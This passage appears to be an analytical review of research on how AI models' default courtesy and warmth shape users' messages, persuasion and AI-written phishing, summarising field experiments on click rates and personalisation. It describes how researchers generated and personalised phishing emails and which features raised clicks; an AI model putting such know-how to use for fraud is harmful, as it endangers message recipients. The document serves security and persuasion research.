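Style instructions weaken a model's default manner but don't remove it. Van Nuenen also asked the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone, which reduced the average effect by 32%. The change in emotion words shrank by about 55%, but the loss of first-person pronouns shrank by only 10% to 15%. Van Nuenen suggests that the instruction is better at preventing embellishments than removals. If so, a user can suppress added emotion more easily than the impersonal style.

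Asking a model to edit less also has limited effect. When Abdulhai and colleagues told the models to make only minimal edits, pronoun use still fell by 31% to 56%.

Nguyen and colleagues made a more extreme request, asking one model, Qwen 3 30B, to rewrite AI-written emails so that they would score 1 out of 7 for both empathy and formality. The model failed when given only the instruction, but did better after seeing examples of blunt emails by people. This agrees with the earlier finding that samples of a person's writing shift a model's style more than a general description does. Even with examples, the model predicted blunt emails by people poorly. Its "perplexity" on them, roughly the number of equally likely words it was choosing between at each step, was 10.8, compared with 2.4 on blunt emails that a model had written.

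The result comes from a single mid-sized model, so it doesn't show that current assistants can't write coldly. It does suggest that some styles take more effort to get than others. A user may get courtesy without asking for it but may have to describe or demonstrate bluntness to get it.

### What users change before sending

Users can also edit out the model's manner themselves. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this. Their 81 participants chose kinds of writing where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote some of the texts entirely themselves. For others, they supplied the details, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini, and spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves.

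The researchers measured style with a model that can recognise texts by the same author. Editing made the drafts 0.55 standard deviations more similar to the participant's own writing and 0.41 less similar to AI text. But the edited texts were still much closer to AI text than to the participant's own writing, by 1.43 standard deviations. For tasks where style mattered most, the similarity score with AI text fell from about 0.73 to 0.69, while the score with the participant's own writing rose from about 0.51 to 0.56.

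Participants didn't seem to notice the remaining difference. They rated their edited texts as no less representative of their style than the ones they had written alone. They do seem to have noticed some signs of AI writing, since their edited texts had five times as many contractions as the drafts and they removed 23% of the em dashes, but they usually left in words typical of AI writing. Some cut flowery praise from a eulogy, and others added sentimental phrases. Baumler and colleagues measured overall style, not warmth, so we can't tell whether the drafts' warmth was more or less likely to survive editing than their punctuation.

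The email experiment with Japanese and American employees measured something closer to courtesy. Sakai and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and analysed emails by 175 full-time employees, 86 Japanese and 89 American, who wrote in their own languages. Each participant wrote three emails to an imagined boss: one alone, one with a direct draft, and one with a draft full of apologies, thanks and hedges. The emails asked for a favour, expressed disagreement or refused a task. Participants could edit or ignore the drafts.

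Emails moved towards whichever draft the participant had received. Compared with emails written alone, those based on the courteous draft had 2.60 more markers per 100 words, and those based on the direct draft had 2.09 fewer. The shifts were largest when the draft clashed with the norms of the writer's culture:

| Writers | Change with the direct draft | Change with the courteous draft |
|---|---|---|
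| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

The most likely reason is that people kept most of the draft. On average, 87% to 95% of the words in the final emails came from it, depending on the group and the draft. When people keep a draft nearly unchanged, those who would have written something very different show the biggest change, even if an unfamiliar style isn't especially persuasive.

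Other figures in the experiment also suggest that drafts replace a writer's habits. In Sakai and colleagues' statistical model, two otherwise similar participants who differ by one marker per 100 words when writing alone differ by only 0.07 in their AI-assisted emails. Some of this narrowing would probably happen without AI, because one short email about a different situation is a noisy measure of a person's habits. Still, there is little sign of the individual writer's level of courtesy in the results.

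The size of the shifts is a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers chose drafts that contrasted strongly. They used three models and two prompt languages to generate six drafts for each of nine situations. For each type of email, they picked the situation where the drafts differed most and used its highest- and lowest-scoring drafts. All three courteous drafts came from Japanese prompts, and all three direct ones came from English prompts. An American who asked for a draft in English would therefore be unlikely to get one as apologetic as those that produced the shift of 4.90. The direct drafts are closer to what that person might receive, although they were also extreme. They made Americans' emails slightly less courteous than usual.

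The analysis also left out people who didn't generate both drafts. Only 64% of the Americans generated both, compared with 97% of the Japanese participants. Some of the Americans who never used a draft said they preferred to express themselves or distrusted AI with delicate matters. Nobody sent an email to their boss, so participants may have edited less than they would have with their jobs at stake.

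### Would fraudsters edit more or less?

These participants are only a proxy for fraudsters, who have different skills and reasons to edit. Some fraudsters would probably edit less. A person with a weak command of the recipient's language may be unable to judge the tone of a draft, let alone rewrite it. Baumler and colleagues admitted only fluent English speakers and excluded anyone who never edited a draft, so they left out the people most like such a fraudster. Fraudsters who send many messages also have little time to edit each one. The dating-app studio's model chatted with people directly, with no human editing.

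Other fraudsters have a reason to edit more than an honest writer would. A recipient who recognises AI writing may become suspicious, and a message supposedly from a particular bank or relative has to sound like that sender. But these fraudsters may fail to hide the model's style. Baumler and colleagues' participants were fluent and tried to change the style, but they left most of it in place. A fraudster could also remove the signs that people associate with AI, such as em dashes, without making the message any less courteous.

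Honest users may also edit out excessive politeness because it feels insincere or doesn't sound like them. Fraudsters aren't attached to their own voice in this way, so they will keep the courtesy if it seems useful, or ask for it, as many scam workers do when they use chatbots to polish their tone.

Formality and civility seem to carry over fairly strongly into users' messages, even when users don't ask for them. Several models from different companies produce these features by default, instructions to preserve the user's style only partly remove them, and most people leave them in when they edit. Warmth seems to carry over less and to depend more on the situation. Models wrote empathetic emails when a colleague needed careful handling, but their rewrites of ordinary arguments moved towards a neutral tone. A fraudster who says nothing about tone can therefore probably expect a polished and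 civil message, but not necessarily an affectionate one. None of these studies measured reassurance separately, though it may be the trait most useful to a fraudster. None had a base model write the same messages either, so it remains uncertain how much of the default manner comes from assistant training.

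## Do courtesy and warmth make people more likely to comply?

A courteous message could lead its recipient to like the writer, to believe what the message claims, or to do what it asks. One of these outcomes can occur without another. For example, a person may like a charity collector but give nothing, or pay a parking fine without liking the officer who issued it. A fraudster needs the recipient to act, so liking and belief help only if they lead to action. Many studies measure only one or two of these outcomes, and a result for one may not hold for the others.

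### What politeness does

The anthropologists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson explain politeness as a way to protect "face", a person's public self-image. Face has two sides, which Sharevski, Treebridge and Westbrook (2019), in *Manipulation of Perceived Politeness in a Web-based Email Discourse*, describe as the need for approval and connection (positive face) and the need to stay independent (negative face). Any request threatens negative face, because the person who complies gives up some freedom. Brown and Levinson express the size of the threat as a sum:

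$$W = D + P + R$$

*D* is the social distance between the two people, *P* is the recipient's power over the writer, and *R* is how much the request imposes on the recipient. The larger the total *W*, the more politeness the writer will use.

Suppose an analyst wants comments on a short draft by Friday, and we rate distance, power and imposition from 1 to 5 and add the ratings (the numbers here are invented). If she asks a teammate of the same rank, distance and power are both 1 and the imposition is 2, for a total of 4. If she asks a director she has never met, distance and power are both 4 and the imposition is still 2, for a total of 10.

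Brown and Levinson rank four strategies from least to most polite. With the teammate, the analyst can be blunt: "Send me your comments by Friday." If the request weighs a little more, she can use positive politeness, which appeals to their connection: "We're nearly there! Could you add your comments by Friday?" Negative politeness acknowledges the other person's freedom: "I know how busy you are, but would you have time to comment by Friday?" With the director, she might only hint: "The draft is due on Friday, and nobody outside the team has read it yet."

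Politeness theory describes how writers choose their words, so it doesn't show that polite requests get more compliance than blunt ones. It does imply that readers can infer from a long apology before a request that the request is big or that the writer feels distant. Sharevski and colleagues found some support for this in a preliminary interview study. When they changed the politeness strategy of an emailed request, participants' impressions of the distance, power and imposition changed too. But the study measured only impressions, not whether participants would have done what the email asked.

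If the theory is right, the most effective amount of courtesy depends on whom a fraudster is impersonating. A manager has power over an employee, so *P* is low, and an apologetic email from the manager may seem out of character. A stranger asking for a favour needs some courtesy to seem normal, but it may only keep the recipient from dismissing the message as rude, and more of it might achieve nothing. A model that is equally courteous by default in every message would therefore help with some frauds and hinder others.

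### Liking, authority and scarcity in phishing

Research on phishing has relied less on politeness theory than on six principles of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini proposed:

- **Authority:** people obey experts and those in charge.
- **Liking:** people go along with those they know, like or resemble.
- **Scarcity:** people want what is running out, including time.
- **Reciprocation:** people return favours.
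- **Commitment:** people try to act consistently with what they have already said or done.
- **Social proof:** people follow what others do.

Liking is the principle closest to warmth, so if warmth makes phishing more effective, messages that appeal to liking should do well. In some studies they do. For *Influence Techniques in Phishing Attacks*, Wright, Jensen and colleagues (2014) sent phishing messages to more than 2,600 people in a field experiment. Appeals to liking drew the most responses and appeals to authority the fewest, according to a summary in *Lumen* (Shi, Silva and colleagues, 2021).

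Other researchers have ranked these tactics differently. *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?* cites a study in which people were highly susceptible to authority and less so to liking and social proof. Lawall (2025), in *Quantifying Persuasion*, analysed 300 phishing samples from ten types of attack and found that liking and authority were the best predictors of success. Scarcity was the most common tactic in those samples but did not significantly predict success.

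The findings on age conflict too. Shi and colleagues report that Oliveira and colleagues found authority worked well on both young and older people, while the young were most vulnerable to scarcity and older people to reciprocation. But *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?* cites a study in which authority worked better on younger people and liking worked better on older people.

One likely reason for these conflicts is that researchers count different things. Hable et al. (2024), in *Contextual Influences on Phishing Susceptibility*, point out that some studies count clicks on a link, while others, including the one by Wright and colleagues, count people who disclose their login details. Suppose that 100 people receive an email that appeals to liking, and 30 click and 5 give a password. Another 100 receive one that appeals to authority, and 20 click and 10 give a password. Liking would look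 more effective than authority if researchers counted clicks, but less effective if they counted passwords. *A review of organization-oriented phishing research* describes an actual reversal of this kind, in which younger people were more susceptible at the early stages, such as opening an email, and older people at later ones, such as visiting the fraudulent site.

The studies also differ in their messages and settings. To compare authority with liking, a researcher has to write at least one email for each, and the emails will usually have different pretexts too. If the authority email's pretext is dull or implausible, fewer people may comply for that reason alone. Results also depend on the population. The same review cites research in which older participants at multinational financial organisations were more vulnerable than younger ones, and a study of users of privacy technology companies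 that found no such pattern.

The biggest difficulty in judging the effect of warmth is that "liking" in this research often has little to do with a friendly tone. In *Persuasion and Phishing* (2024), Khadka classified the contents of 200 phishing emails from 2014 to 2023. The category for liking and similarity included a plain notice that the security details for a credit card had changed, presumably because it mentioned a bank the reader might use. Khadka counted words like "please" and "dear" as signs of "integrity" instead. So evidence that liking works may be evidence that familiar names work, and any effect of courtesy may be recorded under another category.

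According to Wright and colleagues' explanation of their results, people were more vulnerable to techniques that made them feel strongly that they were choosing freely. They were less vulnerable to techniques that relied on a made-up shared experience, perhaps because people can often remember whether they have dealt with somebody before.

Negative politeness is meant to protect a person's sense of free choice, and models overuse it. A model's careful courtesy might therefore help a phishing message by making the recipient feel unpressured. This is a conjecture, since the experiment compared influence techniques rather than degrees of politeness. The result for shared experience suggests that false intimacy is riskier for the fraudster, at least in a first message.

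Fraudsters also didn't need AI models to sound positive. Shi and colleagues measured the sentiment of several kinds of text, including news articles, propaganda and a few hundred phishing emails from public collections. On a scale from −1 to 1, the phishing emails averaged 0.635, the highest of any group, while fake news averaged −0.163. The measure relies heavily on individual words, so a phrase like "valued customer" can raise the score of an otherwise cold message. Still, a courteous model may often give phishing emails a tone they already had.

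### Does rapport make AI-written text persuasive?

Experiments on political persuasion are much larger than those on phishing, and several compare rapport with other ways to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies, with 76,977 participants in the UK and 19 models. The models tried to change participants' opinions on political issues, using one of eight randomly assigned strategies in each conversation.

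The strategy closest to building rapport was "deep canvassing", in which the model draws out the person's views and listens to them before making its case. It did significantly worse than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The best strategy, giving the person a lot of facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

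The result suggests that extra listening hurts more than it helps in a conversation of about nine minutes, but it doesn't show that courtesy is useless. A model that spends its first few turns listening has less time left to argue, and the models using other strategies were probably polite too.

The same experiments show that a developer's training choices can affect how persuasive a model is. Of two versions of GPT-4o that are probably the same size but had different assistant training, the newer was 3.5 points more persuasive. That is a bigger difference than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from training a model with 100 times as much computing power. But the newer version's advantage was largest when it was told to use information. It then made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies. So it seems to be more persuasive at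 least partly because it readily produces claims, which a developer could change without making the model colder. Its claims were also less accurate than the older version's.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at why AI persuades. In their first study, models shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. The researchers then coached the debaters and made the AI write messages of human length at human speed. The constrained AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

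Participants also rated their conversation partners on 100-point scales. The constraint changed their ratings of the AI as follows:

| What participants rated | Change under the constraint |
|---|---|
| Strength of the arguments | about −11.8 |
| How much they learned | about −11.8 |
| Feeling understood | −6.8 |
| Enjoyment | −6.4 |
| How human the partner seemed | +7.5 |

The two ratings of information fell almost twice as much as the two closest to warmth. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's advantage comes from how much information it delivers.

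That is probably right for opinions, but the constraint made the AI seem less understanding as well as less informative, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. And with only 13 averages, anything that increases with message length could show a strong relationship with persuasion. The researchers partly address this by showing that the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words. They also found that conversations in which human persuaders relied mainly on stories, shared values or reflective listening were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts. If rapport were a major cause of persuasion, we would expect those conversations to have been more persuasive.

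Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". A fraudster may therefore benefit more from a model's ability to produce plausible detail than from its warmth or courtesy.

### From belief to action

The techniques that change people's opinions may differ from those that get them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. AI models tried to persuade them to sign real petitions on subjects such as animal welfare and nuclear disarmament. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Many phishing attempts involve similar steps, although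 these petitions were genuine and giving an email address is a small risk.

The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second experiment compared eight strategies, and the one that supplied facts about the issue was the best at changing attitudes and the *worst* at getting signatures:

| Strategy | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
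|---|---|
| A combination of all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Planning when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Building from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Effects on attitudes and on signing were essentially unrelated, both across the eight strategies (correlation 0.18) and across the 15 conditions of the first experiment (correlation 0.05). Eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the results are a good reason not to assume that whatever makes a claim believable also makes people comply.

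Warmth may therefore matter more in fraud than the opinion experiments suggest. But none of the eight strategies was simply to be warm, and each raised signing by 16 to 24 points. If such different approaches work about equally well, a change of tone may not make much difference either. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest the main obstacle to this kind of persuasion may be getting people to engage at all.

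Warmth might help most by getting someone to answer a message or keep a conversation going. The petition experiments couldn't measure this, because the researchers paid participants to talk to the model. A conversation of about seven minutes also can't show what happens when someone comes to trust an AI companion over a week or more.

In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional fundraisers, who had worked for a company that used to raise money for Save the Children. After a conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic.

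Participants also found Claude more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the fundraisers, and thought it made stronger arguments. Liking, belief and action all rose together, so we can't tell whether liking or belief, if either, led people to act. Claude was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve. This information was about the consequences of the person's own action, which may explain why it worked so well even though facts about an issue were the least effective way to get signatures.

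A negotiation competition gives the clearest sign that warmth can help secure agreement. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations with one another over things like the price of a chair or the terms of a job. A separate model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and self-interest).

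Warm agents left their counterparts more satisfied and reached deals more often. When they reached a deal, they got less from it than colder agents, while dominant agents got more. In negotiations over several issues, warm agents still gained more overall because fewer of their negotiations failed.

An honest negotiator has to weigh the better chance of a deal against the poorer terms. The terms matter less to many fraudsters, who gain from almost any agreement, so the higher rate of deals is the more relevant finding here. But Vaccaro and colleagues didn't assign warmth at random. People who wrote warm instructions may also have made their agents more willing to concede, which would explain both the extra deals and the poorer terms even if the friendly tone had no effect.

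The negotiators also all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. In a separate part of the competition, 259 people negotiated against the agents, and their satisfaction ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with those of AI counterparts. This suggests that people and models give high ratings to roughly the same agents, but it doesn't show that people agree to more of what a warm agent proposes.

### The same facts in a different manner

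Research on consumer complaints comes fairly close to testing the effect of a message's manner alone. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) examined more than 1.1 million complaints about financial companies that people submitted to a US regulator between 2015 and 2024. After the release of ChatGPT, companies granted relief, such as a refund or a correction, for 49.3% of the complaints that a detection program rated as almost certainly written with AI help, compared with 39.9% of those probably written by people alone.

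People who use AI may differ from those who don't in ways that could explain this gap. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of AI use from two facts about each complainant's area that help predict it: how many households have internet access, and how many residents speak a language other than English at home. This method assumes that these facts affect a company's decision only through AI use. The researchers estimated that AI help raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). The assumption is open to question because areas differ in many ways, but the researchers controlled for income, education and the substance of each complaint, and found no significant link between the two facts and relief before such AI models were available.

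In three further experiments, a total of 1,010 people played the part of complaint handlers. They read complaints that contained the same facts but differed in clarity, coherence and professionalism, and they were more likely to grant relief when they read the improved versions. Their decisions were hypothetical, but together with the results from real complaints, they are good evidence that the way a model writes can affect what people do.

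Shin and colleagues tested qualities that overlap with the polished, civil style that tends to remain in the messages users send. That style is the part of a model's manner that most reliably reaches recipients, and it has the best evidence of an effect, but it is also the part least connected with a warm persona. A model trained to be brisk and impersonal could still make a complaint clear and professional, and the experiments didn't test whether friendliness would have added anything.

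*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) gives some idea of how much style matters compared with substance, although AI systems, not people, made the decisions. Two models rewrote financial complaints in 36 styles typical of writers of different ages, education levels, social classes and locations, and were told to preserve every fact. Three AI systems then chose a remedy. In the main test, on 1,000 complaints, the share of complaints awarded money differed by at most half a percentage point between groups of writers. These differences were mainly associated with vocabulary, grammar and politeness.

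Priest also changed the facts while trying to keep the style the same. One edit added a documented error by the bank, and another turned the problem into the customer's mistake. The systems responded 49 to 387 times more strongly to changes in the relevant facts than to changes in style. People may well be more sensitive to style than these systems, and the rewrites didn't make complaints systematically better or warmer. That could explain why the differences are much smaller than the 6.9 points in the study of real complaints.

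Keeping the facts fixed was also difficult. When two other models checked a sample of the rewrites, one flagged 3.3% and the other 11.7% as containing factual changes that could reasonably affect the remedy. An experiment on warmth would face a worse version of this problem, because a model that makes a message more reassuring can easily add a promise or leave out a condition.

An honest complainant has to stick to the facts, so better writing is one of the few ways to improve the odds, whereas a fraudster can also invent facts. If human readers respond even a few times more strongly to facts than to style, a fraudster gains more from a better pretext than from a warmer tone, and whether a model helps devise the pretext would matter more than how warm or courteous its writing is.

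## Are AI-written phishing emails more effective, and is their tone the reason?

Phishing emails pose as legitimate messages to get the recipient to click a link, pay or disclose something. Researchers have sent AI-written ones to thousands of real inboxes and counted the clicks, which is closer to real fraud than studies of petitions or complaints about banks. In several of these tests, the AI-written emails got many more clicks than ordinary phishing emails. But many of the AI-written emails mentioned the recipient's own work, and some had better grammar or were more courteous. Because these differences occurred together, the extra clicks are weak evidence that tone matters.

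### How AI-written phishing reads

*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 56 papers on phishing text written by language models. According to the studies it cites, AI-written phishing has fewer spelling and grammar mistakes than human-written phishing, and its vocabulary and sentence lengths are closer to those of legitimate business mail. It also has more verbs and pronouns and fewer numbers, which may mean that it emphasizes action and contact with the reader more. These features don't amount to warmth, since a curt demand also contains verbs and pronouns.

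The review also reports that AI-written phishing combines a wider range of persuasion principles than human-written phishing, which relies mainly on authority and scarcity. But the evidence about human-written phishing comes from an earlier paper by the same group, apparently a version of the *PEEK* study discussed below, so the review does not independently confirm that study.

In a new analysis in the review that is more relevant to warmth, Chen and colleagues used a program to score human-written and AI-written messages for each persuasion principle. The median score for liking was 0.70 higher in AI-written phishing than in human-written phishing, but the gap was larger in harmless messages, at 0.81. We would expect this if models write in a friendly tone by default, rather than being especially good at charming victims. But the human and AI messages came from different collections, so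 differences in subject or date could explain some of the gap. "Liking" also covers more than a friendly tone, as it does in other phishing research.

The style of AI-written phishing emails also depends on the model. When several models wrote emails from the same prompts, the share that directly told the reader to go to a link or page ranged from 37% for OpenAI's model to 84% for Google's.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *PEEK*, argued that some AI-written phishing plays down urgency and lowers emotional tension, using tentative words like "may" and "ready to" where traditional phishing uses "must" and "have to". In their view, the calmer tone may keep people reading longer and give other kinds of persuasion more time to work.

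They reached this conclusion in four steps:

1. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 11,000 human-written phishing emails, while a second network tried to distinguish its emails from real ones.
2. They had ChatGPT rate how much each new email resembled phishing, and discarded the 15% or so that it didn't recognise as phishing.
3. They used an algorithm to find emails with unusual vocabulary, which picked out 945 of the model's emails.
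4. They compared the wording of these 945 with that of ordinary phishing emails.

About 43% of the unusual emails used at least five of the six persuasion principles, compared with 18% of the ordinary ones. The evidence on urgency is mixed. The median score for scarcity was lower in the unusual emails, at 0.63 compared with 0.86. But a second pair of medians, which the paper also presents as a sign of reduced urgency, rises from 2.38 to 2.94, and the words "urgent" and "warning" were slightly more common in the unusual emails.

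Even if the drop in urgency is real, the way the researchers selected emails could have produced it. Urgent wording is one of the most common features of phishing, so an algorithm that selects for unusual vocabulary will tend to skip urgent emails. Human-written phishing emails chosen in the same way might also be calmer than average. The ChatGPT filter probably had the opposite effect, because it removed emails without obvious signs of phishing, including a courteous note from a bank that invited the customer to check recent transactions.

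The study is also poorly suited to detecting the influence of assistant training. The model had just learned from thousands of human-written phishing emails, which would weaken any style it had before, and the analysis of wording didn't compare a base model with an assistant-trained one. *PEEK* therefore shows that a model can write phishing emails that apply less pressure, but not that assistant training makes it more likely to do so.

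Chen and colleagues warn in their review that fluent or convincing text is not evidence of effective phishing. Most of the studies they cover assessed whether the emails were plausible, and far fewer measured whether anyone clicked, disclosed information or paid.

### Two early experiments

Two small experiments provided much of the early evidence on clicks. In both, the participants were mostly students and others connected with universities. They had agreed to receive marketing emails but didn't know the researchers would track their clicks.

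In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) sent 112 people emails about offers from Starbucks. One group received an existing phishing email, and another received one written by GPT-4. A third received an email that people had designed using a published set of rules for making deceptive messages credible and relevant. The fourth received an email made using both GPT-4 and those rules.

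The following year, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested 101 people. This time an AI tool searched the web for information about each person in the AI groups and used it to write an individual email. These are the click rates from both experiments:

| Type of email | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
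| Ordinary phishing | 19–28% | 12% |
| Written by AI | 30–44% | 54% |
| Written by human experts | 69–79% | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 43–81% | 56% |

The 2023 results give little support to the idea that an assistant's polished manner is a major advantage. All the emails concerned the same company, and GPT-4's emails did better than the ordinary one but much worse than the experts'. Some participants also said they trusted the same features that made others suspicious.

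Heiding and colleagues present the 2024 results as a sign that AI models had become better at deception. The models probably had improved, but the AI emails in 2023 were not tailored to individuals, so the experiments don't show how much of the improvement in results came from the models and how much from the personal information. The human experts' emails did worse in 2024 than in 2023. In 2024 the experts sent their whole group a single email offering research positions to students of any subject.

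Participants' comments in 2024 suggest that personalisation helped the AI emails succeed. About 40% of those who gave reasons in the AI groups said that personalisation had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the human experts' group and nobody in the control group. The AI and human emails did equally well on presentation, a category that included text, spelling, grammar and layout. The researchers had also given the model long instructions designed to make the emails as persuasive as possible, so even a clear effect of tone would not have come from the model's default manner.

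Each group in the 2024 experiment had only about 25 people, so the control group's 12% is three people, and 54% is thirteen or fourteen. The review by Chen and colleagues repeats a figure from Microsoft that AI-enabled phishing operations reach click rates of up to 54%, compared with roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. Both numbers match the experiment's, so they probably come from it rather than from observations of criminals.

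### A field experiment with 7,700 employees

The best evidence comes from a much larger experiment at TU Braunschweig, a German university. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent test emails to 7,741 employees as part of the university's regular security training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, USENIX Security 2026). The employees had been warned that a phishing exercise was coming, but not exactly when. The researchers made sure the spam filter let the emails through.

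The researchers searched the web for each employee using only the person's email address. They found information about 4,010 people and nothing about the other 3,731. They then sent people either the same generic email or a personalised one based on what they had found.

| Type of email | Writer | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic | GPT-4o | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
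| Personalised | Small open model | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised | Human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper gives a click rate of 10.0% instead of 10.4% for the AI-personalised emails because, for that group, it divides clicks by emails sent rather than emails delivered.

The paper's headline result is that personalisation made the click rate 2.74 times higher. It doesn't explain the calculation, and dividing 10.0% by 3.9%, the overall rate for generic emails, gives only 2.6. The published figure does appear if we count the human-written personalised emails together with the AI-written ones:

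$$\frac{354/3276}{144/3653} = \frac{10.8\%}{3.9\%} \approx 2.74$$

The 2.74 ratio seems to cover all personalised emails, including the very successful ones written by a person. The ratio for AI-personalised emails alone is about 2.6.

A bigger problem is that the generic and personalised emails mostly went to different kinds of people. About 85% of the generic emails went to employees with no information online, who could not receive a personalised one. Only 3.6% of these employees clicked, so they seem to have been harder to fool, or perhaps less active. The researchers anticipated this and also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have information online. Of the 547 whose emails arrived, 32 (5.9%) clicked.

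Among people with information online, AI-personalised emails got about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic ones (rough 95% confidence interval: 1.25 to 2.5). Personalisation probably does work, but this fairer comparison suggests a smaller effect than the headline figure. The ratio also reflects differences other than personal details, because the two kinds of email had different subjects, senders and AI models.

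### The generic emails as a test of tone

The two generic emails come closest to a test of tone. The human-written one tersely told staff to change a password by a set date. GPT-4o's politely invited them to take a short survey, promised confidentiality, and thanked them. The survey email did slightly worse, whereas we might expect it to have done better if courtesy and reassurance made people much more likely to click. The difference is well within the range of chance, and the results are compatible with a true difference of anywhere from 1.6 percentage points in favour of the blunt email to 0.9 in favour of the courteous one.

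This is some evidence against a large effect, but the emails also had different pretexts. A password that is about to expire gives people a stronger reason to act than a survey does, so courtesy may have helped the survey email make up for a duller subject. The difference in pretext could also have favoured the survey email, because the university had used similar password emails in two exercises in 2024 and some employees may have recognised the trick. With only one email of each kind, the comparison cannot separate the effect of tone from the effects of other differences between them.

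The researchers also chose which AI email to send. GPT-4o wrote three, and they picked the survey because it would suit the whole staff. The other two were less gentle. One said that places were limited and registration would close in three days, and the other warned that people who didn't complete a course might lose access to internal tools. The model produced both reassurance and threats from a single request. The email that staff received was courteous partly because the researchers chose it, so its tone doesn't show that the model has a fixed manner.

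Other field tests of generic phishing have had similar or more favourable results for AI. Czybik and colleagues cite a test by Bethany and colleagues, with 9,129 participants at another university, in which AI-written emails did as well as human-written ones. They also cite research by Weinz and colleagues in organisations of various sizes, where AI-written emails did better than traditional phishing in some cases. These tests are large, but AI authorship changes an email's content as well as its tone, so they can't isolate the effect of tone.

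### What made the personalised emails work?

The personalised emails came from Phi-4, a small model that the researchers had trained further on example phishing emails written by GPT-4o. They chose this model after ten volunteers compared emails from several models for plausibility, tone and fit with the recipient. They also told it to keep a respectful tone and avoid exaggerated praise. Tone could have contributed to the emails' success, but the researchers had asked for that tone.

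The results for human-written personalised emails make it harder to credit the assistant's manner for the AI emails' effectiveness. A senior security researcher wrote to 100 randomly chosen people, spending five minutes on research and two on writing, and used the same kind of public information and the same invented senders as the AI. The click rate was 24.2%, with a plausible range of about 16% to 33%, all of which is well above the AI's 10.4%. Perhaps the human was better at choosing which detail to mention or wrote in a more natural tone, but the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The researchers also chose small models that an attacker could run privately, and a stronger model might have narrowed the gap.

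The AI's results also varied with the amount of information it had about the recipient, in a surprising direction:

| Amount of information | Click rate for AI-personalised emails |
|---|---|
| Low | 12.7% |
| Medium | 12.1% |
| High | 6.3% |

Czybik and colleagues suggest that when the model had a lot of information, it paraphrased more and lost the concrete details that made an email seem personal. They found only slightly less overlap between the profiles and the emails in the high-information group, where the typical email reused 17% of the profile's words, compared with 18% in the other two groups. People with a large online presence may instead be more careful, or receive so many invitations that they ignore them. They also clicked a little less often on the generic emails, though not significantly.

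The click rate differed by a factor of two across the three groups, even though the same model wrote to all of them under the same instructions, presumably in much the same tone. Who the recipients are, and how well the email suits them, can evidently matter a great deal even when tone hardly changes.

### What recipients say about tone

The university experiment surveyed people who had clicked, but only 19 completed the survey. Recipients of AI-personalised emails reported little pressure, and curiosity was their strongest motive. A gentle tone could explain these answers, but so could an invitation to an interesting conference. The survey also didn't ask people who hadn't clicked what had put them off.

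*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) collected much more detailed reactions. GPT-4o wrote eight phishing emails for each of 180 American workers, using increasing amounts of information the workers had supplied about their jobs. Participants knew the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

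| Information in the email | Convincingness | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Plus name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Plus responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Plus a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The increase in people's intention to click was statistically significant only between the first level and the last. Stated intentions are also a poor guide to how often people would really click. Even the least personalised emails got 31.9%, compared with 3.7% for GPT-4o's generic email at the German university. The personal details were accurate because participants had provided them, whereas a fraudster has to find them and may get them wrong. Still, the pattern is consistent with the field experiment's finding that an email tailored to its recipient tends to do better.

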